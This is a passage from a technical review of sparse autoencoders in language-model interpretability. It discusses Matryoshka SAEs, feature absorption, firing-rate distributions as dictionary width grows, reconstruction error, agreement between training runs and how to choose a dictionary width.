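Absorption is not inevitable in a wide dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent it by training several dictionaries inside one another. Each smaller dictionary consists of the first $m$ latents of the full one and must reconstruct the activations alone. Apart from an auxiliary term for dead latents, the loss is

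$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

Suppose the general latent for female words is among the first 300 latents and the one for "Lily" comes later. If the general latent did not fire on "Lily", the 300-latent dictionary would reconstruct that token badly. The loss is therefore lower if the general latent stays active even when the specific one also fires. In an artificial test with parent and child features, an ordinary SAE's parent latent stopped firing whenever a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent kept firing.

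The general latent then keeps its firing rate, as in the table's third row, where the total doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. At a fixed L0, these extra firings leave fewer for other latents, which helps explain why Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse. In *SAEBench*, they ranked fifth of seven SAE types on reconstruction at L0 values below 100.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores in that benchmark on Gemma 2 2B, and their scores worsened only slightly as width increased. Karvonen and colleagues report an advantage of 30% to 40% for such hierarchical SAEs on some tests, including absorption. The overall advantage was clearest at L0 values of 40 to 200. At higher values, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other types.

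Nesting also has limits. Training takes somewhat longer, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that different training runs need not produce the same latents. The loss does not directly protect against absorption when a general latent and a specific one first enter at the same dictionary size, because no smaller dictionary contains one without the other. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs too, so absorption may not be the only source of gaps.

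### What share of the added latents goes to each outcome

Stitching provides the only estimate of how many latents are new. Bussmann and colleagues say that when a dictionary doubles in width, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent novel concepts. This figure is easy to misread. Half of the latents in the larger dictionary would be enough to keep one counterpart for every old latent, so the share of *added* latents that are novel is much higher than a third.

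The next table assumes that every old latent keeps exactly one counterpart and that any other reconstruction latents come from splitting or composition.

| | From 768 to 1,536 latents | Overall figure of 35%, per 1,000 old latents |
|---|---|---|
| Added latents | 768 | 1,000 |
| Novel | 657 | 700 |
| Extra reconstruction latents | 111 | 300 |
| Novel share of added latents | 86% | 70% |

Subtracting the 6% of latents that lack a counterpart even at equal width lowers these shares to roughly 74% and 58%. The shares would also be lower if some old latents had disappeared and several new latents had replaced others.

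These estimates of the share that represents new concepts are probably still too high. Some specific latents count as novel even though they came from a split, and latents that absorb cases from a general latent might too. The "short" latent, for instance, has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S". The estimates also come from GPT-2 Small, and the narrowest SAE has only as many latents as the activations have dimensions. A dictionary that small lacks latents for many common concepts, so doubling it should uncover more new ones than doubling a dictionary with a million latents.

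No published figure gives the share of added latents that cause absorption or the share that are composed. The absorption rate measures the share of words on which general latents fail, and one specific latent can account for many of these failures or none. The 55% from the meta-SAE measures variance explained. For the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the evidence consists of individual cases such as San Francisco and earthquakes.

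The stitching results also leave out firing rates, but the sum rule limits what they can be. For every 1,000 latents in the smaller SAE, the larger one has 700 novel latents and 1,300 reconstruction latents. If L0 is constant, the reconstruction latents together fire at most as often as the old 1,000 did, so their mean rate is at least 23% lower. If novel latents fire no more often than reconstruction latents on average, the drop is at most 50%. The exact drop depends on how often novel latents fire, which researchers could measure directly in the public GPT-2 SAEs.

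## Whether the distribution settles as dictionaries grow

Researchers mean different things by settling. The firing rates could stop changing, their distribution could keep its shape while the rates fall, or the dictionary could reach a stable set of latents. In GPT-2 Small, the wider dictionaries that Bussmann and Leask studied contained novel latents, so the narrower ones had missed some features. Researchers disagree about whether widening a dictionary would ever stop adding novel latents.

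### Rates, shape and the set of latents

Firing rates cannot settle while L0 is fixed and the number of alive latents, $A$, keeps growing, because their mean, L0/$A$, keeps falling. Common latents may keep their rates, but the others must then fire even less often. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and those of Skierś and colleagues were both still gaining alive latents at the largest width, so neither group had reached a point where the rates could settle.

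Whether the shape settles is open to evidence. To remove the overall fall, multiply every firing rate by $A$. The rescaled rates then average L0 at any width. If the shape has settled, the latent halfway down the ranking has the same rescaled rate in every dictionary, and so does the latent a tenth of the way down. Write $u = r/A$ for this relative rank. For a rank–frequency curve that is a power law with exponent $s$, the rescaled rate is

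$$A\,p \approx L_0\,(1-s)\,u^{-s} \quad (s<1), \qquad A\,p \approx C\,u^{-s}A^{-(s-1)} \quad (s>1)$$

When the exponent is below 1, $A$ drops out of the formula. For example, with an L0 of 32 and an exponent of 0.5, the median latent has a rescaled rate of about 23 at every width. When the exponent is above 1, the rescaled rate at any given relative rank keeps falling as the dictionary grows. The shape therefore settles if widening the dictionary splits the existing latents evenly, but not if it leaves them intact and adds rarer ones.

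No one seems to have published firing-rate histograms rescaled in this way. The coverage curves for Claude 3 Sonnet coincided after the same rescaling, but they describe concepts, not latents. In the SAEs on machine-learning abstracts, the spread of the rates stayed the same at a *k* of 64 and grew at a *k* of 16. The rescaled histograms probably can't match exactly across widths anyway, because some latents fire very often. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens has a rescaled rate of about 3,300 among 16,384 alive latents and about 105,000 among 524,288. If such latents keep their firing rates as the dictionary grows, their rescaled rates move further from the rest of the histogram.

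Peng and colleagues found a pattern closer to appending in their SAEs on text embeddings. The larger SAEs had about as many common latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare latents. In k-means clustering, by contrast, which assigns each text to exactly one group, all the groups shrank as their number grew. But they raised the SAEs' *k* from 32 at a width of 4,096 to 128 at 131,072, so the mean firing rate fell only 8-fold while width grew 32-fold. The extra firings made it easier for the wide SAEs to keep their common latents, and the same comparison at a fixed *k* might look more like division.

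Leask and colleagues call a set of units, such as a dictionary's latents, canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. If the set is unique, another training run should produce the same latents. If it is complete, a wider dictionary would add nothing new, and if its latents are atomic, a wider dictionary should not split them. Dictionaries could meet part of this standard, for example if every run produced the same common latents but lacked many rare ones.

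### The case for a hundred times more features

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had captured only a small fraction of the model's features. By Olah's count, the SAE had about 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also has information about small coffee shops there and can answer questions about which streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in text.

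That would be at least 1.3 billion features. If the threshold rule held that far, a dictionary with a latent for each would cover concepts that appear about once in a billion tokens. The distribution of firing rates would then have a lower limit, but one a hundred times lower than anyone has reached. Olah also suspects that models have features for memorised passages, and these could be even more numerous and rarer. Without a much more efficient training method, features below some frequency may be impossible to find in practice.

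The argument is weak where it infers how the model stores knowledge from what the model knows. A model could represent a coffee shop by combining features for the neighbourhood, for coffee shops and for the words in the shop's name, instead of having a separate feature for it. The case for separate features is even weaker for street intersections, because 100 streets form 4,950 pairs and a model could answer questions about an intersection using features for the two streets. The multiplier may also be wrong for other topics, since people write a lot about San Francisco and the dictionary may cover other topics more completely.

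### Width as resolution

A dictionary's width can also be seen as setting its level of detail. Bricken and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent that fired on all base64 text. With 4,096 latents, they found three that together covered about the same text: one fired more on letters, one fired more on digits, and one fired on base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. With 16,384 latents, they found many more base64 latents.

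Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, so the features could eventually settle as dictionaries grow. Many of these features would form tight clusters, and a narrow dictionary would cover each cluster with a few less specific latents. Finding the correct number of features would then matter less, because a narrow dictionary would still be a usable summary. Latents sometimes merged as well as split between one width and the next, so they do not form a simple tree of ever finer categories.

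In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) suggest that an SAE divides activation space into useful categories that can be divided further. This division would then have no endpoint, and no dictionary width would be the correct one. The number of latents would depend on how much detail the researcher wants.

Peng and colleagues prove a result that limits this view. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ of $M$ fixed directions, and the inputs include a rich enough variety of combinations. Then any dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions that also reconstructs every vector exactly must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs, so $M$ is a well-defined number under these assumptions.

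The proof does not show that ordinary training will find those directions. For dictionaries narrower than $M$, a separate theorem guarantees the recovery of a feature if its frequency is large enough compared with the total frequency of all features beyond rank $N$. If the frequencies follow a power law with an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the number of features covered by this guarantee grows as

$$N^{1-1/\alpha}$$

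At an exponent of 1.5, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than this minimum. The guarantee is not useful for exponents below 1, such as those Michaud and colleagues measured in two Gemma Scope SAEs.

### Errors that remain as width grows

In both views, what an SAE misses consists of features it has not found yet or has found only at low resolution. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) argues that such features account for only part of what an SAE misses. The paper uses "dark matter" for the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas Olah used the term for rare features.

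In one comparison of Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths, run on the same tokens at an L0 of about 60, multiplying a narrow SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a wider SAE's error well. The prediction became less accurate as the gap in width grew but remained good overall. The wider SAEs therefore reconstructed poorly mostly the same passages as the narrower ones.

This pattern alone does not exclude missing rare features. If a passage depends on a concept that is too rare for either dictionary, both will reconstruct it badly. To separate the possibilities, Engels and colleagues split the error into two parts. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation vector as well as possible, which gives

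$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + n(x)$$

Here $Bx$ is the linear error and the remainder, $n(x)$, is the nonlinear error. A feature without a latent is still present in $x$ as a direction, so a linear map can partly recover it. Missing features should therefore appear mainly in the linear error. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE.

In a middle layer of each of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0, so nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part of the error. Engels and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on the two parts. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable latents than the one trained on the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. Leaving it out still harmed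 the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

A better choice of latent activations reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so a weak encoder does not explain most of it. Another possible cause is that error on curved feature manifolds falls slowly. This error may also contribute to the constant term in the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues.

These results weaken one argument for a huge number of rare features, because a large remaining error doesn't necessarily mean that many features are missing. They don't show that SAEs have learned every feature, though, since the linear error was still falling and Engels and colleagues attribute some of it to features that wider SAEs had yet to learn. Reconstruction error can therefore approach a floor while the dictionary is still gaining rare latents.

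### Agreement between training runs

If a model has one correct set of features and SAEs can find it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training nine TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired up the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

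Two runs shared only 42% of their latents. About 35% of the latents in each of the nine SAEs had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30% of them. On Pythia, agreement fell as width or *k* grew and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

The number of shared latents can grow even as their share of the dictionary falls. The Pythia figure corresponds to about 14,000 shared latents and the Llama figure to about 39,000, though these come from different models and so don't establish a trend. Extra width adds mostly rare latents, and if those are the hardest to reproduce, they will lower the share even if every common latent reappears.

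In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measured how agreement between independently trained SAEs depends on how often their latents fire. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M, matched latents across runs, and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched decoder directions.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
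| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The average similarity over the whole dictionary was about 0.80. This is not directly comparable to the 42%, which is the share of latents that pass a strict test on both encoder and decoder. Song and colleagues also used a narrower dictionary on a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the best agreement.

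The relationship with frequency is less regular in the nine SAEs of Paulo and Belrose. The most frequent latents appeared in every run and the rarest in only one, but many latents that did not reappear fired more often than latents found in all nine. An uneven allocation of latents might explain this. In artificial data with groups of features, Song and colleagues found that the number of latents devoted to a group grew as about the 1.4 power of the group's frequency, so a group 10 times as common would get about 25 times as many latents. A dictionary can therefore have both more latents than it needs for common features and too few for rare ones, and runs can learn different latents in both cases.

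A larger experiment suggests that some differences between SAEs arise because they divide the same region differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

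The unstable latents differed in every run, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. The subspace spanned by such latents could therefore stabilize even if the individual latents never do.

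More data does not seem to remove this ambiguity. As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still growing, but more and more slowly. Most of the stable latents disappeared when the same procedure was applied to a GPT-2 with random weights, so the stable latents in the real model reflect something the model learned.

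Studies disagree about which type of SAE learns the most reproducible set of latents. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable latents in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, though these had worse reconstruction than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent. But on Pythia, Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent, and that ReLU SAEs had more latents that rarely fire, which lowered their average consistency.

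Latents also agree only partly across widths and datasets. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of latents persist in all wider SAEs. When they trained SAEs of equal width on different text datasets, between 26% and 59% of the latents matched, compared with at most 15% of the directions from principal component analysis. Some general latents disappeared at medium widths and later returned, but this may be an effect of L0, because it did not happen when the narrower SAEs used the same *k* as the widest ones. Much of the apparent instability across widths could therefore come from a *k* that is too small.

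### What reaching the end would look like

With artificial data, we can say what a settled distribution should look like, because the number of features is known. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features, about 34 of which are active on an average sample, and the rarest occurs on about 0.05% of samples. As a flawless SAE widened to 16,384 latents, each new latent would pick up the next most common feature, extending the histogram toward lower frequencies. At 16,384, the mean firing rate would be 34/16,384, or about 0.21%. Doubling the width to 32,768 would add 16,384 dead latents and leave the alive latents and their firing rates unchanged.

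If the distribution settled completely, the number of alive latents would level off, the left edge of the firing-frequency histogram would stop moving, and each latent would have one counterpart with the same firing rate in a wider dictionary. A larger test sample would not reveal any rarer latents.

Real training could hide such an endpoint. A method that revives dead latents might make the spare ones learn features that already have a latent. If every feature in the example were split evenly between two latents, all 32,768 latents would be alive and their mean firing frequency would fall to 0.10%, as though the SAE were still learning rarer features. Comparing decoder directions could reveal the duplicates if they point the same way, but not if the latents tile a manifold.

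*SynthSAEBench* does not test this directly. It recommends a width of 4,096, on the grounds that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than there are features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with more latents than true features, in a much smaller experiment. The table compares that experiment with two others by the average similarity of matched directions. All the SAEs were TopK, and the features within each experiment were equally common.

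| True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAE still found the features (0.95), but separate runs agreed less well (0.77). Several latents could match the same feature about equally well, and different runs settled on different ones. Part of the gap also comes from the measure, because the comparison with the true features counts only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between runs counts all 160.

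If this pattern holds more generally, agreement between runs should peak near the true number of features and fall on either side. In a real model, only the last column of the table can be measured, and a low value could mean too few latents or too many. Agreement on Pythia declined with width, which could mean that the dictionaries had passed the peak. Undertraining is at least as good an explanation, because those SAEs all trained on the same amount of data and longer training improved agreement.

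Training can miss the features even when the dictionary has the right width. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the three SAE types that recovered almost none of the features still explained 67% to 73% of the variance. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Every run reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. About ten times as many latents as true features were active per sample. By the sum rule, the mean firing rate was therefore about ten times that of a correct dictionary of the same size. This means that a low, stable error does not show that firing rates have reached their final values.

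### Limits that can imitate an endpoint

A limit of the experiment can also cause a plateau. The table lists the main limits and a way to check for each.

| Limit | What levels off | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training tokens | Left edge of the histogram | Train the same width on more distinct tokens |
| Too little compute | Alive latents and reconstruction error | Train the widest SAE for longer |
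| Latent death | Alive latents | Use another training method at the same width and L0 |
| Test sample too small | Alive latents and left edge of the histogram | Count firings on at least 10 times as many tokens |

If an SAE needs a minimum number of examples to learn a feature, the amount of training data limits how rare a learned feature can be, however wide the dictionary is. Firing frequencies would then plateau as width grows, and a larger dataset would lower that plateau.

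Training every width for the same number of steps has a similar effect, because each latent gets less training in a wider SAE. Latent death can also make it look as though the model has few features left to find. On Qwen3-8B, the number of alive latents grew much more slowly than width until Naihin and Stambler raised L0 as well.

Even when training has succeeded, the test sample can make the number of alive latents appear to plateau. If a wider dictionary adds latents that fire only once per 100 million tokens, about 90% of them would not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens and would be counted as dead.

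These limits can also act together, so relaxing only one may not reveal rarer latents. Observing them requires enough training tokens for the autoencoder to learn them and a large enough test sample to detect them. A plateau is therefore convincing only if it remains when both are increased.

### Choosing a width in practice

As of 2026, researchers have no accepted way to calculate the right width for a model. Bricken and colleagues looked for a method that would minimise the total information needed to describe the SAE and its data. But this measure did not track how interpretable the latents were, and it sometimes favoured SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token. They instead read examples, checked firing rates and reconstruction error, and tested methods on artificial data.

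Most choices of dictionary width now depend on available compute and the purpose of the SAE. Public collections offer a few standard sizes, and the recommended 262,000 latents for Gemma Scope 2 is a practical default, not an estimate of how many features the models have. Studies that need many training runs usually use narrower SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues could train 96 SAEs partly because most of their work used only 16,384 latents.

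For a particular concept, the threshold rule gives a rough first estimate of the width needed, as long as the researcher allows for dead latents. If the rule gives a million alive latents and half the dictionary is likely to be dead, the width should be about 2 million. Checking for the concept in a trained SAE is more reliable than this estimate, and training on text where the concept is more common may take less compute than adding latents.

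A narrower dictionary is often easier to use for a broad overview of a layer, and Matryoshka SAEs provide several levels of detail at once. When reproducibility matters more than coverage, researchers can train several SAEs with different random seeds and measure how well they agree. Song and colleagues recommend routinely reporting this agreement, broken down by firing frequency, and show that it can help to choose *k*. Using agreement to choose a width is riskier, because it could favour a narrow dictionary simply for having fewer rare latents.

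Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of 16,384 latents from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Since the latents that reappear least tend to be the rare ones, this selection probably also shortens the rare tail.
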